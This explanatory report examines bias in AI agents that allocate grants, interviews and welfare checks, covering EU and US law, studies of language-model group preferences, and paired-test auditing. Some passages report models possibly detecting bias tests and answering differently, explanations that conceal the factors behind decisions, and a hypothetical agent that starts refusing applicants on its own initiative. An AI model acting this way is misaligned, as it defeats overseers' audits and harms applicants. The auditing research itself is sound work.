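| Start of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
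| Start of duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Before using the new permission, the city could run paired tests with invented applications, which need no sensitive data. Even if those tests show no preference, the agent could still underrate group B, for example by ignoring debts to relatives. To check, the city must compare scores with the actual need of real people in each group, and it can then explain in its records why invented data was not enough. The permission covers only finding and correcting bias, so the city could not keep the ethnic data to score next year's applicants.

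The EU AI Act might not have covered the Austrian model, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI suggest that ordinary logistic regression can fall outside that definition. If so, the Act's duties would apply to an agent that sorted job-seekers but not to a simple equation that had the same effect on a mother looking for work.

### When a general-purpose agent starts deciding

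The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems for screening job applicants, assessing consumers' creditworthiness and deciding who gets essential public benefits. A supplier can avoid this classification if its system only does preparatory or narrow procedural work, but not if it profiles individuals. The Act is stricter than Article 22 here, because a system that scores job applicants is high-risk even if a person carefully reviews every score.

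Whether a system is high-risk also depends on its intended purpose, which the supplier sets in its instructions and advertising. Suppose a city buys an agent to sort its post, and the supplier's instructions rule out decisions about benefits. An employee then asks the agent to rank applications for hardship grants. This changes the agent's purpose, so once the high-risk duties apply, Article 25 will treat the city as the provider of a high-risk system. "Provider" is the Act's term for the developer responsible for a system.

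The city would then have the duties of a software manufacturer. It would need a risk management system, checks on the data, technical documentation, logs and human oversight, and would have to assess and register the system before using it. As a public body using the system, it would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and tell applicants about the agent. Rejected applicants could ask for an explanation of the agent's role, even if an official made the final decision. Few cities could do all this for a tool they had bought to sort letters, so in practice Article 25 discourages them from using the tool for such tasks.

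The original supplier would no longer be the provider of the city's version. It would normally have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly said that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. If it had instead advertised the agent for assessing benefit claims, it would be the provider from the start.

The company that trained the underlying language model has separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. It must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these duties specifically requires testing whether the model favours one group when it ranks grant applications.

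The Act fits less well if the agent takes on a new task that nobody gave it. The city might tell the agent to answer routine letters and pass on the urgent ones, but the agent might begin telling weaker applicants that they don't qualify. Article 25 applies when someone has changed the system's purpose. A regulator could say that the city changed it by letting the agent continue once officials knew, but that would not cover refusals sent before they knew.

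The GDPR and the equality directives apply from the agent's first refusal, whatever the agent's purpose, and the city is responsible for that refusal because the agent was acting on its behalf. The city can reduce the risk by denying the agent permission to send refusals or close files. The city should also check which applications the agent never passes on, because an official who sees only the "urgent" letters can't correct the agent's judgement about the rest.

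## How language models divide money and interviews among groups

The developers of Austria's job-seeker model published the weight it gave to being a woman. A language model has no list of such weights, so researchers infer its preferences by giving it matched cases and comparing the results. These cases have included appeals for money, job applications and hypothetical choices about whose lives to save. Which group a model favours often depends on the task.

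### Six hundred appeals for help

In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), fourteen models did a task much like the grant agent's, assessing 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote 75 texts by hand, using 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns as a guide, and made eight versions of each by changing the name to suggest a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Survey respondents had rated people with these names as similarly competent and hard-working, so a gap in the models' assessments is less likely to reflect class. The models returned only numbers, with their step-by-step reasoning turned off or down.

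| Task | What the model received | What it returned | Racial gaps compared with white claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | One appeal | A priority from 1 to 5 | Black +0.09 points, Hispanic +0.06, Asian +0.05 |
| Ranking | Two, four or five appeals | An order of priority | Asian 0.067 places lower, Hispanic 0.044 lower, Black no clear gap |
| Allocation | Two, four or five appeals | A division of $10,000 | $36 on average in obvious tests and $121 in disguised ones, ignoring direction |

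A gap of 0.09 points is small. The average would differ by that much if one in eleven appeals scored one point higher with a Black-sounding name than with a white-sounding name. Spread evenly over everyone, the gap would be about 2.25 points on the grant agent's scale of 0 to 100. That could still change who gets one grant, because the group B applicant with 71 would overtake the group A applicants with 73 and 72, and the one with 72 would lose the grant.

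The models favoured minorities when they rated appeals one at a time. When they ranked appeals side by side, they clearly penalised only Asian claimants. Hispanic claimants also ranked lower, but that gap could be due to chance. Black claimants lost their advantage but did not fall behind.

Lukk did not test what causes the reversal. One plausible explanation is that a generous rating takes nothing away from anyone else. Developers train models not to sound prejudiced, and a model can err towards generosity when it rates a single appeal. In a ranking, somebody has to come last, and stereotypes that a model would never state openly may determine the order of similar appeals. Lukk cites earlier research arguing that comparisons reveal such stereotypes better than separate judgements do. An agent could therefore favour different people when it scores a city's 400 applications singly than when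 it sorts them in batches, even if the city regards the two as the same procedure.

### Obvious and disguised tests

Lukk ran the allocation task in two ways. In the obvious test for race, each prompt contained four copies of one appeal, each under a name associated with a different race. In the disguised test, each prompt contained four different appeals, and Lukk rotated the names across prompts so that each race was paired equally often with each appeal. No single disguised prompt looked like a test of bias, but Lukk could still calculate the effect of race from the whole set.

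Most models gave everyone $2,500 when the appeals were identical, and the median model did so every time. In disguised tests, the median model split the money equally only 2% of the time. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, about 5% of an equal share, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

Lukk offers three possible explanations for the equal shares. The models may recognise that someone is testing them. They may have seen so many similar bias tests in training that they respond to the format without inferring its purpose. Or equal shares may be the right answer when the appeals are identical. The third explanation is true, but it doesn't explain why a name should make a difference once the stories differ. A model then has to weigh one hardship against another, and a name could change the outcome when the judgement is close.

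Lukk calculated the $121 by averaging the size of each model's gap and ignoring its direction, so the figure doesn't show which race did better. Random variation also raises such an average, and there is probably more of it when the stories differ, so some of the increase may be noise.

### How people explain their need

The reason people gave for needing money mattered far more than their names. Each story came in five versions. In one, a tenant can't pay the rent and gives no particular cause. In the others, the tenant

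- was laid off after months of weak sales
- quit in the hope of finding better work
- was fired for missing shifts because of drinking
- was fired for the same reason, but has started treatment and been sober for over 30 days.

On average, people with an outside cause such as a layoff got $469 more than people who had made a choice that went wrong, who in turn got $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. The gap between the first and last groups, $1,160, is nearly ten times the racial gap in disguised tests. Treatment or a similar effort to change added an average of $795. One model, Grok 4.20, added $3,508, while the other 13 averaged about $590.

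Lukk's instructions used the term "funding priority" without defining it. In a smaller set of disguised tests, Lukk added a phrase about who was most deserving. The median funding gap between cases attributed to outside causes and those attributed to bad choices then rose from $165 to $381, so an operator's wording can shift more money than a claimant's name does.

This is the bigger problem for the grant agent, because the city wants to measure need, and a tenant two months behind on rent needs the same amount whatever the cause. Blame is not a protected attribute, but it can overlap with one, since US disability law can cover alcoholism. Lukk had no human comparison group, so the experiment can't show whether officials would have divided the money more fairly.

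### Interviews for matched résumés

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger gaps in hiring. They took real résumés, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked models whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. With a simple prompt, the warnings kept the gaps close to zero.

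The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and any gap favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when given a description of Meta, the owner of Facebook. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule.

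Suppose 400 equally qualified applicants, half from each of two groups, compete for 100 interviews. A 12-point gap in interview rates would give one group 62 interviews (31%) and the other 38 (19%). The lower rate would be 61% of the higher one, well below the four-fifths (80%) threshold.

Removing names would not have solved the problem. In another test, the researchers replaced names with membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Derek Mobley, who alleges that Workday's software worked against people like him, went to Morehouse. The experiment did not include Workday's tools, so it doesn't refute his claim, but it shows that he can't assume which group a biased model will favour.

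The models' explanations did not reveal these preferences. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or sex as a reason. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision changed when only the race or sex changed, and found no acknowledgment of either.

### Editing the model instead of the prompt

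Because the warnings were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks altered what happens inside the model. As a model reads, each of its layers represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The edit has four steps:

1. Give the model invented cases about people of different races and sexes, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's. After some rescaling, the difference gives a direction in the activations that tracks race or sex.
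3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, move its activations to the midpoint and leave everything else unchanged.

If the averages along the race direction were 3 for Black applicants and 1 for white ones, the edit would put everyone at 2. After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked for the colleges, although the researchers had built it from cases that never mentioned them. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

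The researchers could test this only on open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. An employer that rents a closed model would have to ask the developer to make the edit. The method looks legally safer than a bonus because it puts everyone at the same point and its racial data comes from invented people. An employer that installed it before any applications arrived would also be designing a test rather than changing its results, a distinction made in *Ricci*.

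### Newer models and other questions

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white, and 13 of them also judged pairs that differed by sex. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. The others either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points. Most of them favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap for race or sex.

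That result is encouraging but limited. The prompt gave the company's name, the job title and the location, but no description of the company's culture or rule about the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks also found small gaps with simple prompts, so GPT-5.4-mini might still show a preference in a more realistic setting. The change since 2023 is also less certain than it looks, because only one of the models dates from that year.

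Men did better when models estimated pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% on average. The descriptions differed as well as the names, so the men might be "decisive" and the women "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronoun still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

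An employer that used one model to choose interviewees and set salaries might favour women for interviews and then offer them lower pay. The two preferences would not cancel out, because a man who was denied an interview gains nothing from a woman's lower salary.

### How many lives for one

Some researchers look for a model's general values instead of its decisions in one task. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made models choose A or B between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or a different number in another. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked A would count as indifferent.

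They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ that best fit the choices. The probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)), where Φ converts the standardised difference into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the model chooses the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time.

Finally, the researchers fitted a curve for each country, a·ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives saved. The constant b reflects how much the model values people from that country, and a reflects how much that value rises with N. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan than for the United States, the model values one Japanese life as much as about 10 American lives (e^2.3). The researchers reported roughly that rate for GPT-4o, which ranked American lives lowest of 11 countries and Nigerian lives highest.

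The formula can produce a very large exchange rate from a modest preference. If the model's choices depended half as strongly on the number of people, so that a was 0.5, the same difference in b would give a rate of about 100 to 1. A large exchange rate may therefore mean that a model strongly prefers one group, or that its choices depend little on how many people are involved.

Later in 2025 a blogger applied a similar method to race and sex. Claude Sonnet 4.5 weighted a white life at about an eighth of a Black life, and GPT-5 weighted white lives at about a twentieth of others. Grok 4 Fast came close to weighting lives equally. All the models favored saving women over men, though Claude Haiku 4.5 treated one woman as equal to only about 1.5 men. The same model ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest among several immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second lowest. The two terms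 describe the same people, so the method partly measures the effect of the label.

### Rewording, neutral answers and reasoning

The original question did not specify what would happen to the people the model didn't choose, so it could be read as a question about which piece of news is better. News that someone in Nigeria has survived an illness has different implications from the same news about an American. In one rerun of the experiment, GPT-4o's answers implied an exchange rate of 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life. The rate fell to 1.7 when the question specified that the other group would die.

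A model's preference among groups can disappear when the model is allowed a neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally across nationalities when it could answer neutrally, but ranked them when it could not. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models on a wider range of preferences. When the models could answer that the options were equal or that it depended, they did so 48% to 100% of the time.

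This objection is weaker for an agent that hands out a fixed number of grants, because it can't answer "neutral" when one grant is left for two applicants who scored 72 and 71. A preference that appears only in forced choices could decide such cases, although a question about terminal illness is a poor way to measure that preference.

Exchange rates also move much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer, according to a *Utility Engineering* co-author. An operator could therefore require reasoning, but the hiring experiment shows that this doesn't always remove a preference.

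### The same question in a different setting

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found that models' exchange rates between outcomes were unstable even when the models could reason. Five models made 1.2 million choices, either with no setting or after being told they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of their values hardly changed across the settings, but for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of 1.89.

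The researchers also asked the models to compare countries on traits such as beauty, culture and democracy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting clearly changed the result in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the amount of randomness. With no setting, all five models leaned further towards richer countries than they did on average across the settings, so a bare questionnaire has its own bias too.

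None of the settings involved handing out money or jobs, so the study doesn't show how much a grant agent's preferences would vary. But its results make it risky to assume that an exchange rate from a questionnaire applies to grant decisions.

### Agents that act for someone

If people let agents act for them, group preferences can also enter the process before anyone scores an application. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had GPT-5.4 play invented characters of different races, gender identities and political views, with 20 characters per group. Each character chose between two reasonable actions in an everyday situation. The researchers collected 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed.

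In 20 cases about how to contact someone, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as online booking, 40% of the time, compared with 57% for White, Black and Asian characters. Only a quarter of very conservative characters completed the census online, while all characters in the other groups did. In almost half of the 506 cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, despite their different backgrounds and personalities. When the researchers reran 306 of the cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups kept the same order in over 90% of them.

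The researchers were looking for such cases and rewrote scenarios that showed no gap, so the total doesn't show how common the problem is. The prompts also told the model who each character was, but a real agent might have to guess.

Suppose an applicant's agent phones the grants office instead of using the online portal because it assumes that people like the applicant prefer to talk. The applicant may then have no written record for an appeal, even if the city scores everyone the same way. If the city's own agent helps people apply and makes the same assumption, the city is treating applicants differently, and comparing their scores would not reveal it.

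Human reviewers may miss stereotypes. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 people which cases most needed review, and some accepted a stereotype because it seemed realistic. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought women would behave that way.

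### Using the evidence in a discrimination claim

Suppose an employer's AI agent rejects an applicant from group A, and a published study has found that the underlying model favours group B. The study would be most useful early in a lawsuit. It could help make the claim plausible and support a request for the employer's prompt, model version and records. In the EU, the applicant could combine it with statistics about the employer's own decisions to try to shift the burden of proof to the employer.

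The study would not show how the employer's agent treated this application. In the hiring experiment, adding a description of the company turned almost no gap into a large one, so a result from one prompt may not hold for another. An employer also can't rely on GPT-5.4-mini's neutral result with a simple prompt to show that its own agent didn't discriminate.

The evidence also has to match the claimant's group and the agent's task. A white man denied an interview could cite Karvonen and Marks, and a woman offered a low salary could cite Keita and colleagues. An Asian applicant could cite Lukk against an agent that ranks applicants side by side, but an employer whose agent rates them one at a time could cite the same study in its defence. The $121 gap alone would help none of these claimants, because it doesn't show which group the model favoured.

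Even a relevant average may not prove that one person was rejected because of race or sex. In the example with 62 and 38 interviews, 162 members of the disadvantaged group are rejected. About 24 of them would have been interviewed if their group had been selected at the other group's rate. That is about 15% of those rejected, far short of the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually require. Even under Title VII's easier motivating factor rule, an applicant's best evidence would be a paired test of their own file, using the employer's actual prompt.

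The employer may respond with a paired test in which identical applications got identical scores. The applicant's expert should then ask whether the model could have detected that it was being tested, because most of the models in Lukk's study divided money equally between identical appeals but not when the stories differed.

Exchange rates would be the weakest evidence. They concern imaginary emergencies, change with the wording and often compare nationalities, which many discrimination laws don't cover. Like the other studies, they can't show that an employer intended to discriminate. But an employer that had read about a preference in the model it used would find it harder to argue that it had no reason to check.

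## Testing a deployed agent for unlawful weighting

An employer or a city might use a second agent to check its first agent's decisions for bias. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, tested that arrangement in a simulated disaster where patients arrived over time and competed for a few hospital beds. Each patient had a twin with the same injuries and story but one difference, such as nationality, religion, body type or brand of phone. Arslan counted a pair as biased if the twins had different outcomes.

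In one version, a single call to a language model assessed the patient, allocated the bed and audited its own decision. In the other, nine agents divided the work: four assessed patients, three allocated beds and two audited the allocations. Across 2,304 pairs, 6.9% had biased outcomes with one agent and 6.1% with nine, a difference small enough to be chance. However, dividing the work made bias easier to notice. The single agent flagged well under 1% of its own decisions, while the separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on which of five rules they were checking.

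### Why auditors missed biased decisions

Even with separate auditors, 30% of the biased outcomes went unnoticed. The counts in the table follow from Arslan's percentages.

| Audit capacity | Biased outcomes | Reviewed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 38 | 38 | 31 |
| One review per turn, in order of arrival | 32 | 21 | 18 |
| One review per turn, riskiest cases first | 24 | 22 | 19 |

Overloaded auditors caught 18 of the 21 biased outcomes they reviewed (86%), about the same rate as auditors with unlimited capacity, who caught 31 of 38 (82%). Their judgement was no worse, but they never reviewed a third of the biased outcomes. Arslan then reran the overloaded version with auditors starting on decisions that refused a bed or whose stated reasons mentioned a protected attribute. With no extra capacity, they reviewed 92% of the biased outcomes instead of 66%.

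These results come from one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and a few dozen biased outcomes. The improvement in coverage is probably real, but the rise in the share caught, from 56% to 79%, could be due to chance. Sorting by stated reasons may also help less in hiring, where Karvonen and Marks found that models never mentioned race or sex as a reason.

The 6% figure may be too high as well. Arslan attributes every difference between twins to the attribute but reports no control pairs of completely identical patients. Such pairs could also be treated differently, because a language model can answer the same question differently twice and one patient may arrive just after the last bed is taken.

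Arslan could count the bias that auditors missed only because every patient had a matched counterpart. Real applicants have none, and someone who reads a single file can't see how the agent would have scored it under another name, so the operator has to create the counterparts itself.

### Recognising a regulated task

A general-purpose agent can take on new tasks, so the operator needs to check each one as it arrives. The check should cover any task whose output can change who gets a job, loan, home, school place, medical care or public money, or how soon they get it. This effect may not be obvious from the request. An agent told to "sort these messages by urgency" is allocating money if the messages are appeals for help and the fund may run out. The operator could have its software pause any task in which the agent scores, ranks or filters people, or sets the prices they are charged, until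 a named employee approves it.

That employee then works out which laws apply, based on who runs the programme, who funds it, what it hands out and where the applicants live. Those laws determine what the operator should measure.

| Rule | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Disparate treatment (US) or direct discrimination (EU) | How far the score changes when only the attribute, or signs of it, change |
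| Disparate impact (US) or indirect discrimination (EU) | Each group's success rate, and how well the criteria predict need or job performance |
| New York City's hiring-audit law | Success rates by race and sex |
| GDPR Article 22 on automated decisions | How often human reviewers depart from the agent's result, and why |

The laws also determine which attributes to test. A US lender must include marital status, and an EU employer must include religion and sexual orientation. A name often reveals none of these, so the test files need other details, such as a spouse or a place of worship.

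### A disguised paired test

The test should copy the agent's real work, with the same prompt, tools, batch size and form of output. Lukk argues that differences in format help explain why earlier studies of language models contradict one another.

An agent that sees identical applications side by side can detect that it is being tested, as most models did in Lukk's study. The operator can avoid this by putting the applications in separate batches. If the grant agent scores two files at a time, for example, each batch could hold one file about flood damage and one about a lost job.

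| | Flood damage | Lost job |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | Group A name: 70 | Group B name: 77 |
| Batch 2 | Group B name: 75 | Group A name: 72 |

The group B scores average 76 and the group A scores average 71, so the agent favours group B by five points, even though neither batch contains twins. Lukk used a larger version of this design, with five names for every combination of race and sex, so that one unusual name could not decide the result.

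The operator should also submit some files twice unchanged, a control the triage simulation lacked. The operator can then use how often the two results differ to estimate how much of any difference between twins is noise.

### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose the operator records only who gets a grant. In 4% of pairs, just the group B version wins, and in 2% just the group A version does. In the other 94% both versions win or both lose, so those pairs don't show which group the agent favours. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the preference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of pairs needed is approximately

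(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 + 0.02) / (0.04 − 0.02)² = 7.84 × 0.06 / 0.0004 = 1,176.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A slightly more precise formula gives 1,175 pairs. A test of that size would produce about 47 pairs that favour group B and 23 or 24 that favour group A. With only 200 pairs, the expected split is 8 to 4, and a fair coin tossed 12 times gives a split at least that uneven 39% of the time.

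Comparing scores can reveal a preference with far fewer pairs than comparing decisions. Suppose the agent adds five points to every group B application, and the operator makes twins of all 400 applications from the grant example. Only five of them, with scores of 73, 72, 71, 70 and 69 before the bonus, would win in one version and lose in the other. All five would favour group B, but five coin tosses all land the same way 6% of the time, so the result would just miss significance at the 5% level. The scores, however, would differ by five points in all 400 pairs. Even if the gaps varied with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 32 pairs would be enough to detect an average gap of five (7.84 × 10² / 5²).

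The operator still needs the agent's decisions to find out whom the preference harmed. If the agent returns only a yes or a no, the operator has to run the larger test.

A rigid rule is much easier to detect than a slight preference. The EEOC sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over recruiting software that, in Chien and colleagues' summary of the allegation, rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The company settled. According to the EEOC's complaint, one rejected applicant reapplied with the same details but a later date of birth and was offered an interview. The two applications amounted to a paired test with a single pair.

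### Logs and records

Invented files may leave out whatever triggers a preference in real ones, so the operator should also review a sample of real decisions. The triage simulation suggests starting with the cases most likely to have gone wrong. For the grant agent, those are the applications near the cutoff and those where it used an unusual tool or source. Starting with refusals would barely narrow the work, because 300 of the 400 applicants are refused.

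Part of the sample should be random, because nobody can be sure in advance where the risk lies. If 5% of files have a problem, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A reviewer can then resubmit each sampled file to the agent with the signs of group membership changed.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a system that checks individual hiring decisions in roughly this way. It keeps protected attributes in the audit and out of the model that scores applicants. It sends suspicious cases to a person instead of changing the result automatically, because a false alarm could harm the candidate the audit is meant to protect.

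To repeat a test or answer a discrimination claim, the operator needs the application as the agent received it, the full prompt, the model version, any tool outputs, the other files in the batch and the resulting score. *Pramana* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to record the evidence behind each claim they make, notes that without such records, auditors of an opaque hiring system have to reconstruct every candidate's score from logs. Reconstruction may be impossible for an agent that searches the web, because the pages it read can change or disappear.

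### The four-fifths rule

Paired tests check for unequal treatment, but an employer can also check for unequal results by comparing groups' success rates. The best-known standard for this comparison is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The employer divides each group's success rate by the highest group's rate and checks whether the ratio is below 0.8.

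The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions. The table shows the results of both for three versions of the interview agent, which chooses 100 people from 200 applicants in each group.

| What the agent does | Interviews, A and B | Ratio | Gap in a paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores group membership | 60 and 40 | 0.67 | none |
| Adds 5 points to group B | 58 and 42 | 0.72 | 5 points |
| Adds enough points to group B to equalise the result | 50 and 50 | 1.00 | at least 11 points |

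Here the ratio improves as the unequal treatment gets worse. An auditor who looked only at ratios would prefer the last agent, which an American employer could almost never lawfully use. Paired tests alone aren't enough either, because the first agent would pass them even if it was rejecting people in group B for reasons unrelated to the job. An operator therefore needs both measures, and should investigate the agent's criteria when the ratio is low but the paired test finds no unequal treatment.

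The ratio is unreliable in small samples. If 6 of 20 applicants in group A and 4 of 20 in group B succeed, the ratio is also 0.67, but choosing ten of those 40 people at random would give a split at least that uneven 72% of the time. If 60 of 200 and 40 of 200 succeed, the ratio is the same, but random choice would give a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. Chien and colleagues add that technical researchers have given the rule too much weight.

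The rule may soon lose its official status at the EEOC. The commission sent its plan to withdraw the 1978 guidelines for White House review in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November, to take effect in January 2027, but none had appeared by early December. Withdrawal would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines, and disparate impact would remain in the text of Title VII. Employers would still have a practical reason to calculate the ratio, because a rejected applicant's expert will. The law firm Ogletree Deakins adds that such statistics are only a method of measurement, and that data can also help prove intentional discrimination.

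### New York City's audit law

New York City requires employers to publish ratios of this kind. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains that the employer must put a summary on its website, with ratios by race and sex, and that penalties start at $500. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool ten business days before using it. The law doesn't require an employer to reach any particular ratio.

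Many tools produce scores instead of decisions. For those, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and each has 100 applicants above the median, but the 100 applicants who get interviews include 60 from group A and 40 from group B. The published ratio would be 1.00, while the ratio for interviews would be 0.67.

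*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also don't say whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision. That matters for an agent that summarises CVs for a manager, because the summaries could be biased even if the scores aren't. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to carry out these audits. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), lists data reliability among the law's practical problems.

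Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. This result is hard to interpret because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A missing report therefore doesn't prove a violation. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit up to November 2024 and found 44 reports. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

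New York City did little to find out which employers were breaking its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city agency that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency relied on complaints but had received only two. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, staff sent only three to the right place.

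The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency also has more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner. It still may not make hiring software a priority.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

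Amsterdam tested its software much more thoroughly than New York requires and still could not make it fair. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, using 15 facts about each applicant but no protected attributes such as sex or ethnicity. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results, which the city shared.

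Fairness could mean several things here. The table compares the first version's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |

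The model appeared biased against foreigners on the first three measures but against Dutch citizens on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. When groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating, no imperfect model can equalise all these measures at once. The city chose to equalise the second measure, to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

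It then ran the model on past applications and had staff investigate the flagged ones again, without consequences for the applicants. Non-Western nationals were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged. To correct this, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the opposite among applications that had not deserved it. This weakened the link in the training data between non-Western nationality and deserving investigation, and the gap almost disappeared.

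Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged without cause, and the correction, which reweighted by nationality, widened that gap. Still, the City of Amsterdam wrote in a public register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

From June to August 2023 the city used the model on all new applications. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreign applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation found something hardly changed. The city shelved the model that November.

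Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. A low threshold would explain the extra investigations but not why the errors shifted towards women and Dutch citizens. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones, and three months may have been too short to measure small groups reliably.

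Caseworkers had also wrongly investigated women more often than men. But the model replaced them completely during the pilot, so the city couldn't tell whether the model did better or worse than they would have. An operator that tries out an agent should have people decide a random share of cases without it, for comparison. After every correction, the operator should also repeat its bias tests on live cases for all groups, not just the one the correction was meant to help.

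### When data on race or sex is missing

Amsterdam had data on its applicants' nationality and sex, but most American employers lack this data for many applicants. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* lists this as one reason for the low compliance in New York.

Constangy's *The Big Ten* describes a plan to drop the record-keeping rules attached to the 1978 guidelines, which may widen the gap. In July 2026 the EEOC separately proposed to abolish the reports in which employers break down their workforce by race and sex. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued among other things that collecting such data may have unintended effects, according to the law firm Littler. The EEOC proposal matters less for applicants, because the reports cover employees and losing them would have little direct effect on a test of who gets rejected.

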